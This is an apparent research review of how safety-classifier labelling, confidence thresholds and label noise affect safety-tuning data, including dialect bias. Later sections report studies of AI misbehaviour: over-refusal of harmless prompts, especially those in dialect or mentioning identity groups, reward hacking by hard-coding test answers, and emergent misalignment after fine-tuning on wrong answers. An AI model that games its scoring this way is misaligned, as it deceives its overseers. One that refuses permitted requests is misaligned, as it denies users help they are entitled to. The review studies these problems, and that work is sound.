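A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [ P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ) ]

In the following invented example, each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups differ only in their average margin.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 | Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
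| B | 0.2 | 58% | 66% | 28% |
| C | −0.2 | 42% | 34% | 28% |

The threshold helps group A most. Group B improves too, but its gap with A widens from 26 points to 31. In group C, most predictions are wrong even before the threshold is applied, and the confident ones are wrong more often. If A makes up most of the pool, average accuracy still rises, and a developer who looks only at the average will think the filter has worked.

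Jones and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for symmetric margin distributions that meet a condition on their shape, which normal distributions satisfy. For these distributions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and never raises it if accuracy starts below 50%. They also compared real filters with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but distributes them without regard to group. If two groups have the same bell-shaped margin distribution, except that one is shifted towards mistakes, the real filter does no better than the hypothetical one for the worse-off group at any threshold.

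They then tested five datasets, two of them made up of text. Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five, but results for the worst-off group varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-off group fell.
- On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half the time. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.
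- On CivilComments, where the task was to detect toxic comments, and on the other two datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

Of the five datasets, CivilComments is the closest to safety labelling. The researchers grouped its comments by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Christianity, which classifiers can mistake for a sign of toxicity or its absence. They chose all five datasets because earlier work had found misleading cues of this kind in them, so the results show what can happen more than how often it does.

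The gaps shrank when the researchers trained classifiers to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy in the worst-off group then rose steadily with the confidence threshold. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, but most safety datasets don't record the writer's dialect.

### Dialect

Classifiers often treat some dialects as a sign of harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on African American English. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Part of the problem lies in the human labels, since annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet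 offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

A confidence threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a difference in whose prompts stay in the training data. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested the widely used toxicity classifier toxic-bert and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless prompt in standard English a 6% probability of being harmful. It is then 94% confident that the prompt is harmless, so the prompt passes a threshold of 0.9. If the same request in dialect gets 1.8 times the score, or 10.8%, confidence falls to 89.2% and the filter drops it. An audit of wrong labels would miss this difference because the classifier labelled both prompts correctly.

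The loss can teach the model to treat the dialect itself as a reason to refuse. In the earlier invented pool of 100,000 prompts, 10% were harmful, and the filter kept 4,000 correct "harmful" labels and 72,000 correct "harmless" ones. This example assumes that those prompts were all in standard English and adds 10,000 in dialect, also 10% harmful. The classifier confidently recognises 40% of the harmful dialect prompts, as before, but only 50% of the harmless ones instead of 80%. Counting only correct labels, the filter keeps 400 harmful and 4,500 harmless dialect prompts. Refusals then make up 8.2% of the dialect examples but 5.3% of the standard English ones, although both groups made harmful requests equally often.

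If the classifier also confidently mislabels 3% of the harmless dialect prompts, that adds 270 wrong refusals to the 400 right ones.

Filters can respond to dialect itself, not only to unusual spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests text filters for image generators on dialect versions of prompts and on versions with a similar amount of random typing errors. The typing errors made almost no difference. With one filter, after subtracting their effect, Chicano English raised the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts by as much as 28 percentage points. African American English raised the detection rate on toxic prompts by as much as 20 points, which would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only recall. Indian English made almost no difference with the same filter, so developers can't assume that every dialect is affected.

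*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American Language than for mainstream English, and that the models often gave lower scores to texts in African American Language. A margin rule that uses such a model to filter preference pairs could therefore discard good responses because of their dialect.

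Training on a classifier's labels can widen the gap further. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021), a paper on semi-supervised learning in general, argues that groups a classifier already labels accurately get better pseudo-labels and gain more from them, while groups with low initial accuracy can end up worse off. The argument concerns a model that learns from its own predictions, so it applies less directly to a chatbot trained on another model's labels.

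### The Singlish study

Few developers cover Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) carried out safety tuning in Singlish. They started from SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and trained it on 25,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The prompts were comments from a Singaporean forum and from Reddit, set in templates such as a request to continue the conversation.

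After supervised fine-tuning, they tried DPO and another preference method called KTO. DPO needs pairs of responses, which the dataset had only for harmful prompts. KTO needs only a good or bad mark on each response, so it could also use the harmless prompts.

| Model | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Lion before tuning | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
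| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Then KTO on all prompts | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Then DPO on harmful prompts only | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |

Without harmless Singlish examples in its training data, the KTO-trained model refused 30.6% of harmless prompts instead of 1.0%, and was hardly any safer. A confidence filter would rarely remove every harmless example in a dialect, and the study didn't test whether harmless examples in standard English would have worked as well. But the study does show that a model can learn to be safe in a creole while refusing few harmless prompts.

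The 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity claimed in the abstract seems to refer to the refusal rate. Unsafe responses fell by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%.

LionGuard, a classifier that detects toxic Singlish, may also mislabel refusals that quote abusive terms. The model trained with KTO on all prompts refused 99.6% of harmful prompts, according to a separate classifier, yet LionGuard flagged 8.7% of its responses to them as unsafe. At least 8.3% of the responses were therefore classed as both refusals and unsafe. GPT-4o had a list of harmful Singlish terms when it wrote the training refusals, so the tuned model may repeat such terms when it declines, and LionGuard may be flagging the words. If so, a developer who used LionGuard to filter training responses would discard good refusals.

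### How test sets can hide the loss

If a developer also favours clear cases in the test data, the damage will not appear in the results. Lim and colleagues checked whether their tuning carried over to ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. People had rated each test statement for harmfulness twice, once assuming a machine wrote it and once assuming a person did. The researchers kept a statement only if both ratings were 2 or lower, or both were 4 or higher. This reduced the set from 940 statements to 740.

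Lim and colleagues removed 21% of the ToxiGen statements to get a higher-quality test set, which is a sensible way to avoid scoring a model against doubtful labels. Unsafe responses on the remaining statements fell from 19.5% to 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning and KTO. But safety tuning is most likely to go wrong on the statements they removed. A model that handled 95% of the clear statements properly and 60% of the others would score 95% on the reduced set and about 88% on the full one. The results also don't include refusals of harmless statements, so they can't show whether the tuned model became overcautious about minority groups.

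Leonardelli and colleagues found that human agreement on the test data strongly affected classifiers' scores, and they call for more ambiguous cases, especially in test sets. However, a model can lose points on such cases for a reasonable answer. In *GLiGuard*'s error analysis, a notable share of the guard's apparent false alarms were prompts that arguably deserved a warning. Reporting clear and ambiguous cases separately keeps a low score on the ambiguous ones from lowering the score on the clear ones or being hidden in an average.

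A gap in the training set can also carry over to the test set even if nobody chooses clear cases for the test. Lim and colleagues wrote 21 templates and used LionGuard to check SEA-Lion's responses to them. They kept a template for harmless comments only if at least 80% of the responses to such comments scored below LionGuard's cutoff, and ten templates failed. Those ten therefore appeared in training only with harmful comments, so the model could have learned to refuse them whatever the comment said. If the harmless test prompts left out the same ten templates, the 1.0% refusal rate would not reflect such refusals.

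## Which labels are wrong, how many, and how errors are found

Even a training set with a good mix of examples, including ambiguous ones, can have wrong labels. In the invented pool of 100,000 prompts, 470 of the 76,470 labels that passed the threshold were wrong. The damage depends on which prompts are mislabelled as well as how many.

### Three kinds of label noise

Uniform noise affects both classes at the same rate, as if someone had flipped 5% of the labels at random. Class-dependent noise has a different rate for each class. For example, annotators might mark a fifth of harmful prompts as harmless but almost never mark a harmless one as harmful. Instance-dependent noise also varies with the content of the prompt. A classifier that treats the word "kill" as a sign of harm will mislabel many questions about killing a Python process but very few about baking a cake.

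For the first two kinds, a short formula gives the effect on the labels. Let q(x) be the true probability that prompt x is harmful. This is close to 0 or 1 for a clear prompt, and might be 0.6 for an ambiguous one that 60% of careful reviewers would call harmful. Let a be the rate at which harmful prompts get the label "harmless", and b the rate of the reverse error. The probability that x carries the label "harmful" is then

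q′(x) = (1 − a)·q(x) + b·(1 − q(x)) = (1 − a − b)·q(x) + b

A model that fits the labels well learns q′ instead of q. The table shows q′ for three combinations of error rates.

| True probability of harm | a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | a = 0.4, b = 0.05 | a = 0.05, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 10.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% | 38% | 21.5% | 56.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 62% | 43.5% | 78.5% |
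| 90% | 74% | 54.5% | 89.5% |

When the two error rates are equal, a prompt at 50% stays at 50%, and every other prompt stays on the same side of 50%. The noise only pulls the probabilities closer together, so the model needs more examples to tell them apart. This holds for any equal rate below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and at higher rates probabilities above 50% fall below it and vice versa.

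When the two error rates are unequal, the decision line moves to a true probability of (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b). The line is at 82% in the third column of the table, so a model trained on those labels would treat a prompt that is 70% likely to be harmful as harmless. In the last column the line is at 18%, and the model would refuse many prompts that are probably harmless. As long as both rates are below one half, the model's decision changes only for ambiguous prompts, because a clearly harmful or harmless prompt still gets the right label more than half the time.

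In the invented pool, 4.8% of the kept harmful prompts are labelled harmless (a, 200 of 4,200) and 0.4% of the kept harmless prompts are labelled harmful (b, 270 of 72,270). These errors move the line only from 50% to 52%. Discarding prompts has a larger effect, because the threshold kept 42% of harmful prompts and 80.3% of harmless ones. If those rates held for every prompt in each class, the line would move to 66% even with perfect labels.

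### Why a classifier's errors are worse than random ones

The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every prompt in a class, which is rarely true of a classifier. Suppose a pool has 20,000 harmless prompts, 1,000 of them about stopping computer processes, and 5% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 50 of the 1,000 process questions are labelled "harmful" and 950 are labelled correctly, so a model trained on them learns to answer. If the errors come from a classifier that labels prompts as harmful because they contain "kill", all 1,000 wrong labels could be on the process questions. More data averages out random errors, but it would reinforce this one, because doubling the pool would give 2,000 wrong labels on process questions and still no right ones.

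In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared random and systematic errors. They trained a language model to identify parts of speech in tweets, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. When they flipped labels uniformly or by class, accuracy on correctly labelled test data stayed high. When they used real mistakes by crowd workers who had disagreed with experts, accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors grew.

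Their results also show how systematic errors can go unnoticed. In one version, the labels were the crowd's majority votes, about 20% of which were wrong. The model scored 89.3% against the crowd's labels but only 82.0% against the experts'. In another version, with 5% of labels replaced by those of dissenting workers, the model also scored 89.3% on the noisy test data, but its true accuracy was 92.8%. A developer who tests a model on labels from the same source as its training labels can't tell these two situations apart. People made the labelling mistakes in this experiment, but a classifier's mistakes also depend on the text, so they should have a similar effect.

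A high confidence threshold doesn't remove the classifier's confident mistakes, and it can increase their share of the remaining labels. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 300 of the 1,000 process questions harmful with a confidence of 0.97, and correctly labels the other 700 harmless with a confidence of 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the 300 wrong labels, so the error rate on these questions rises from 30% to 100%. The error rate for the whole pool may still fall, because the threshold also removes doubtful labels on other topics.

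### Finding errors by comparing neighbours

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) carried out the broadest search for label errors in safety data. They report finding and fixing errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets. Seven of the datasets contain the same online comments, from Jigsaw's Civil Comments collection, labelled for different kinds of toxicity. The other four contain conversations with chatbots. People assigned the labels, but the method also applies to labels from a classifier.

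The method compares each label with the labels of similar texts:

1. A pretrained model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. For each text, the method finds the two others with the most similar vectors.
3. It counts how often one text, two neighbours or all three in a group have the same label, and how often they have each mixture of labels.
4. It finds the error rates and the true class shares that best explain those counts.
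5. From these, it calculates what share of the labels in each class is probably wrong.
6. It scores each label by how well it agrees with the labels of the text's nearest neighbours, ranks the labels in each class, and flags those with the lowest scores. The estimate from step 5 sets the cutoff.

Step 4 works because three unknowns can be recovered from three counts. If s is the true share of harmful texts, and all three texts in a group have the same true label, then

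P(one labelled harmful) = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

P(two labelled harmful) = s(1 − a)² + (1 − s)b²

P(three labelled harmful) = s(1 − a)³ + (1 − s)b³

Suppose the three shares are 45%, 32.5% and 25.65%. One solution is then s = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Swapping the two classes gives a second, which the developer can rule out by assuming that most labels are right. By Bayes' rule, 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 89%, of the "harmful" labels are then correct, so the method would aim to flag the worst 11%.

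| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments, seven kinds of toxicity | 2.22% to 5.74% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% |

The two highest figures are due in large part to how the researchers prepared the data. Anthropic Harmless contains pairs of conversations, with the less harmful one marked. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled one conversation in each "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were harmful. They acknowledge that this caused most of the noise. Before cleaning, their method estimated that the labels were no better than coin flips. About half of them would then be wrong, so 15.11% isn't a good count of the errors either. PKU-SafeRLHF has a separate safety label for each response, which is probably much of the reason its figure is lower.

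For the Red-Team data, the researchers also split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One flagged example was labelled harmful, though the user only says they need help with a plan. Without the two Anthropic datasets, the average label error rate falls from 6.16% to about 4.5%.

People did not verify most of the flagged labels. In the one check reported, in-house annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged labels from the Civil Comments toxicity data. They judged 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones wrong. By these annotators' standards, automatically changing all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 labels and made 585 correct ones wrong.

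Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a hit rate of 68.7%, because 415 of the 604 errors were among the flagged labels. But this figure depends on the samples of flagged and unflagged labels being the same size, whereas the method flagged only 4.82% of labels in the full dataset. If the error rates from the check hold there, flagged errors make up 2% of all labels and unflagged errors about 18%, so the method finds only about one error in ten.

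Flagging can still save reviewers time. The annotators agreed with 38% of the method's changes to "toxic", and Zhu and colleagues calculate that reviewing only these comments takes about 90% less work than searching at random. They assume that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled otherwise. The 189 errors among unflagged labels suggest that the true share could be much higher, in which case a random search would find more errors and flagging would save less work.

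Classifiers trained on the cleaned labels did somewhat better. On test examples whose labels the method had not changed, the accuracy of a BERT classifier rose by about one percentage point or less on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Red-Team, and from 48.0% to 63.2% on Anthropic Harmless. On toxicity labels that the annotators had rechecked, its F1 rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. This gain in F1 is surprising, given how many of the label changes the annotators rejected. Perhaps the classifier learned to catch more toxic comments because 903 of the 1,000 sampled changes were from "non-toxic" to "toxic".

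The method assumes that neighbouring texts have the same true label. In safety data, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" could easily be a close neighbour of the same question from someone who wants to hurt a flatmate. The method may then flag a correct label. Such pairs also inflate the estimated error rates. For BeaverTails, the estimates were 11.1% for one class and 15.4% for the other, about twice the share of labels that the method flagged. Zhu and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that the cleaning is cautious, but neighbours whose true labels differ could also explain them.

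The equations in step 4 also multiply neighbours' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. This is a serious problem for labels from a classifier. If the classifier has marked all 1,000 process questions harmful, each label agrees with its neighbours' labels, and the method will find nothing wrong.

### Confident learning and language models

Confident learning compares each label with a model's predictions. The procedure in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts by splitting the data into parts, four in the paper's experiments. The developer trains a model on all but one part and uses it to predict labels for the part left out, then repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.

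Next, the method sets the threshold for each class to the average probability the model gives that class among the examples labelled with it. Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "harmless". If the model gives a prompt labelled harmless a 0.75 probability of being harmful, the prompt passes the "harmful" threshold and the method counts it as a probable error. If the model gives a prompt labelled harmful a 0.90 probability of being harmless, the method does not count it, because 0.90 is below the "harmless" threshold. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about one class than the other.

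The method scales these counts to the size of each class to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. The developer can then remove the suspect examples and train on the rest.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every error under certain conditions, including that the predicted probabilities are not too far off and that noise depends only on the class, as when someone labelling photographs confuses leopards with jaguars at a fixed rate. In their main experiments they flipped image labels at random according to class, so the noise met the second condition by design. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors that people recognised in CIFAR-10, a set of natural images, and those that confident learning found.

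Chong and colleagues used a simpler method. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the noisy labels, then ranked held-out examples by their loss, −log p(given label), with the highest loss first. They also tried averaging the predictions of three such models. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of labels that are wrong.

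| Data | Share of labels wrong | Confident learning | Three language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, dissenting workers' labels | 5% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Tweets, crowd's majority labels | 20% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs, dissenting labels | 5% | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The comparison is a little unfair to confident learning, which was tested with an older and weaker kind of model. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the language models' predictions, the scores on these datasets hardly changed. The better model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of method.

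The advantage almost disappears on the crowd's majority labels, where the errors are most systematic. A model trained on those labels learns the crowd's mistakes, and then rates the same mistakes as likely labels for the held-out examples. A developer who trained a model on a safety classifier's labels to check them would have the same problem.

A language model that hasn't been trained on the labels avoids this problem. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models judge whether one text was factually consistent with another, using 160 examples sampled from each of four datasets. They gave the models four versions of the instructions, averaged the probabilities, and flagged examples where the average confidently favoured a different label from the dataset's.

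The language models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements without seeing either label and concluded that 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. On average, fewer than half of the disagreements were label errors, but the share rose to more than two-thirds when the models' confidence was above 95%. The researchers treated a label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so they would have missed any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators.

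The methods therefore have different blind spots, which matter more for a classifier's labels than for human ones.

| Method | What it compares a label with | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Labels of similar texts | A mistake repeated across similar texts |
| Confident learning, or ranking by loss | Predictions of a model trained on the same labels | A mistake regular enough for the model to learn |
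| Prompted language models | Predictions of models that did not train on the labels | A mistake that those models also make |

If a prompted language model produced the original labels, the last method could miss many errors, because similar models often make similar mistakes. A developer would do better to use a detector that works differently from the labeller, and to have people check some of the labels it doesn't flag. Such checks found the 189 unflagged errors in the toxicity data.

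### Wrong, disputed and badly defined labels

Counting label errors requires assuming that each example has a true label. In the Civil Comments data, Zhu and colleagues treated a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its raters called it toxic, so up to 70% of them could disagree with a "toxic" label. When the method changes such a label to "non-toxic", the new label may only reflect what most raters said.

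Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). To collect its "harmless" part, Anthropic asked crowd workers to provoke harmful responses from a model and choose the more harmful of two responses. It gave them no definition of harm, to get more varied data. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

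Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of those that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% had the kind of response one would want in a safety dataset, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was a problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

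Most of these may not be labelling mistakes, because "chosen" only meant better than the alternative, as with the pairs behind PiKacHHU. The examples below, mostly from the two studies, need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A reply that says you cannot legally hack Amazon, labelled unsafe | Correct the label |
| Disputed label | A description of lock-picking tools, labelled safe | Decide what the policy should say |
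| Badly defined label | A harmful reply, chosen because the other was worse | Label each reply separately |
| Right label, poor example | A string of symbols, chosen as harmless | Write a better reply |

Estimates of how much of the dataset is harmful also depend on the definition. Kumar and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled only 6.6% of the chosen responses in their HH-RLHF pairs unsafe, compared with 43.7% in the audit. The judge was somewhat lenient, but not enough to explain the difference. It assessed single responses against a policy covering four kinds of harm, while the auditors judged whether the model had gone along with the request in each conversation. The two studies may also have drawn on different parts of the dataset. One weakness of the audit is that only one researcher labelled each conversation.

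Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small language models on the dataset. One, GPT-2 Large, refused 61.2% of unsafe prompts, but also 33.7% of safe ones, compared with 0.1% when trained only on the "helpful" part. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, often when it said it didn't understand. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

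The researchers link this to how often such terms appear in each part of the data. "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, were more common in the "harmless" part, where workers were trying to provoke the model. When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell for two models and rose slightly for the third. Correcting wrong labels would not have removed this imbalance, because it comes from which prompts are in the dataset.

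### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, in which a model becomes more confident in its mistakes by training on them, can also raise a wrong label above the confidence threshold. Suppose a classifier gives "How do I kill a zombie process?" an 85% probability of being harmful. If the developer then trains the classifier on this prompt with the hard label "harmful", training pushes the probability towards 100%. In the next round it may be 93%, which passes a 90% threshold that had previously excluded the prompt.

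*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect in image classification. The researchers trained a network on a few labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and many unlabelled ones, which they labelled with the network's own predictions. These were soft labels, which give a probability for every class, and they were updated after each pass through the data. The researchers also added a penalty that pushed each prediction towards a single class. The network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training.

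Two changes reduced the problem. The first, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ and y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

With δ = 0.7, a picture of a cat blended with one of a dog is labelled "70% cat, 30% dog". Training on blended labels makes the network less confident, so it fits its own mistakes less closely.

The second change guarantees a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch, the small group of examples the network processes at each step. With 500 labelled images and batches of 100, a batch would otherwise contain about one. Arazo and colleagues set the minimum at 16. The table gives the share of validation images that the network misclassified.

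| Training method | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own predictions as labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With only 500 labelled images, adding the network's own labels may have increased the error rate. A network trained on the 500 images alone had an error rate of 43.6%, although the researchers measured this on different images and varied the training images more. The two remedies weren't enough for every network. With both, a network of a different design still had an error rate of 29.5%. This fell to 10.9% when the researchers varied the images more and added dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training.

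In safety tuning, this loop arises if a developer trains the next version of a safety classifier on labels from the current one, or uses a chatbot to judge its own training data. Mixup would need adapting for text, because there is no obvious way to blend two prompts. Including hand-labelled prompts in every batch is easier, but it helps with a particular mistake only if some of those prompts resemble the ones the classifier mislabels.

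## What wrong labels do to the trained model

In safety tuning, a harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, and a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful teaches it to refuse too often. The first error is easier to keep out of the training set, but it can do more damage if it gets in.

In the invented pool of 100,000 prompts, 200 harmful prompts labelled harmless and 270 harmless prompts labelled harmful passed the threshold. If the developer has a safety-tuned chatbot answer every prompt labelled harmless, and the chatbot refuses 90% of the harmful ones, only 20 harmful answers reach the training set. If the developer instead uses a model trained only to be helpful, as Mu and colleagues did, the number would be close to 200. No similar step catches the harmless prompts labelled harmful, so all 270 wrong refusals reach the training set.

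### How many wrong labels training can absorb

Correct examples can outvote wrong ones. Suppose the training set has many prompts so alike that the model can't tell which of them the classifier mislabelled, and a share w of them has the wrong kind of response. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises

−[ (1 − w) log p + w log(1 − p) ]

where p is the model's probability of giving the right kind of response. The minimum is at p = 1 − w. With 5% wrong labels, the model would give the wrong kind of response 5% of the time if it samples its responses at random, and never if it always gives the likelier kind.

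A 5% failure rate matters more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, because people can ask again. Someone whose harmless question is refused will almost always get an answer by repeating it, while someone who wants bomb instructions has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 20 independent attempts.

Preference training should be more forgiving of random mistakes. Let h stand for the quantity in square brackets in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the model from the rejected response towards the chosen one. If a share w of otherwise similar pairs has the two responses swapped, the average loss is lowest when

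h = (1/β) · log( (1 − w) / w )

| Share of wrong labels | Wrong kind of response after supervised fine-tuning, with sampling | h after DPO, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 46 |
| 10% | 10% | 22 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Training that reaches a given h multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by exp(h). When 10% of pairs are swapped, the factor is about 3.5 billion, so the wrong response would be very rare unless the original model strongly preferred it. At 50%, training favours neither response, and above 50% it favours the wrong one.

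Both results apply to an ideal case in which the errors are random and training runs until the loss can't fall further. If a classifier labels every question about killing a process as harmful, w is 100% for those questions, even if its average across all questions is low.

Very few bad examples can also undo a model's existing safety tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that as few as 10 adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training. In the *DataRx* experiments, safety data made up only 1% of the examples, and drawing it at random from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate of successful attacks. Both training sets had few correct refusals to offset the harmful answers, so a large safety-tuning set would probably be less affected by the same number of errors.

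An ideal experiment would train one model several times on the same prompts, change only the accuracy of the labels, and measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The fine-tuning experiments that follow are less direct. Researchers either added the errors themselves or swapped one model's responses for another's, and none of the experiments uses mistakes made by a safety classifier.

### Training on wrong answers

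Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about coding, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, and between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others, though the coding sets had only obvious errors. A language model graded each tuned model's answers to new questions on the same subject. The table shows how many answers out of about 100 were poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

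| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The paper is inconsistent about the results at the top of this table. Its abstract and conclusion describe a dramatic decline when only 10% of the data is wrong, but its results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant. The counts of bad answers support the results section.

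The number of answers graded "excellent" did fall sharply when 10% of the training answers were wrong, from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But the higher figures are for GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did not tune a model on entirely correct answers, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop, for instance if the training answers were shorter or plainer than the ones GPT-4o normally writes. The number of errors seems to have had little to do with it, since the tuned model gave 17 excellent answers in finance when 50% of the training answers were wrong and 16 when 10% were.

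The researchers also tested every model at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. By the reasoning above, this can hide errors that are in the minority. A model trained on 10% bad advice might give users some of it at an ordinary temperature but none in the test.

Subtle errors in the training data did less damage than obvious ones to answers on the same subject. When 75% of the legal training answers were wrong, the tuned model gave 10 poor or dangerous answers if the errors were subtle and 41 if they were obvious. The most heavily corrupted finance data, with 90% wrong answers, had the opposite effect on questions unrelated to finance. After training on subtle errors, 38.9% of responses were harmful, compared with 22.5% after training on obvious ones. One of the finance models recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. Researchers call it emergent misalignment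 when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. It did not appear in the finance models when half or fewer of the training answers were wrong, and it never appeared in the coding models.

These wrong answers are an imperfect substitute for a safety classifier's mistakes. When a classifier mislabels a prompt, the response is usually competent. It may be a polite refusal to discuss Python, or an accurate answer to a request that deserved a refusal. The study trained its models on bad advice and graded them for bad advice, so the scores don't measure over-refusal. It also drew its errors at random from across each subject, whereas a classifier's errors cluster on particular kinds of prompt. A safety dataset with 2% wrong labels overall might have 75% wrong labels on questions about killing computer processes. For those questions, the lower rows of the table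 are probably a better guide than the upper ones.

### Labels from a weaker or a stronger model

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, varied the model that produced the labels. A "label" in their experiments is a whole response that the trained model learns to imitate, so it is more like the refusal or answer in a safety-tuning example than the verdict "harmful" or "harmless".

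They first trained open models to misbehave in controlled ways. One version of Llama 3.1 8B learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The researchers then used five methods to generate this model's responses to new prompts, and trained it further on those responses. One method generated three candidates and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, and another had the model revise its first draft.

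Training the model on its own responses made it hack less. Africa and Mani then replaced a quarter or half of those responses with ones from another model, either an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the reward-hacking training or the much stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table gives the change in reward hacking, averaged over the five methods.

| Responses replaced | With the 8B model's | With the 70B model's |
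|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

The paper's figures make sense as relative changes, although it defines them as percentage points. The model's rate of reward hacking was 22.78% before this training, so it could not fall by 39 points. If the changes are relative, replacing half the responses with the weaker model's lowered the rate to about 13.9%, while replacing half with the stronger model's lowered it only to about 22.2%.

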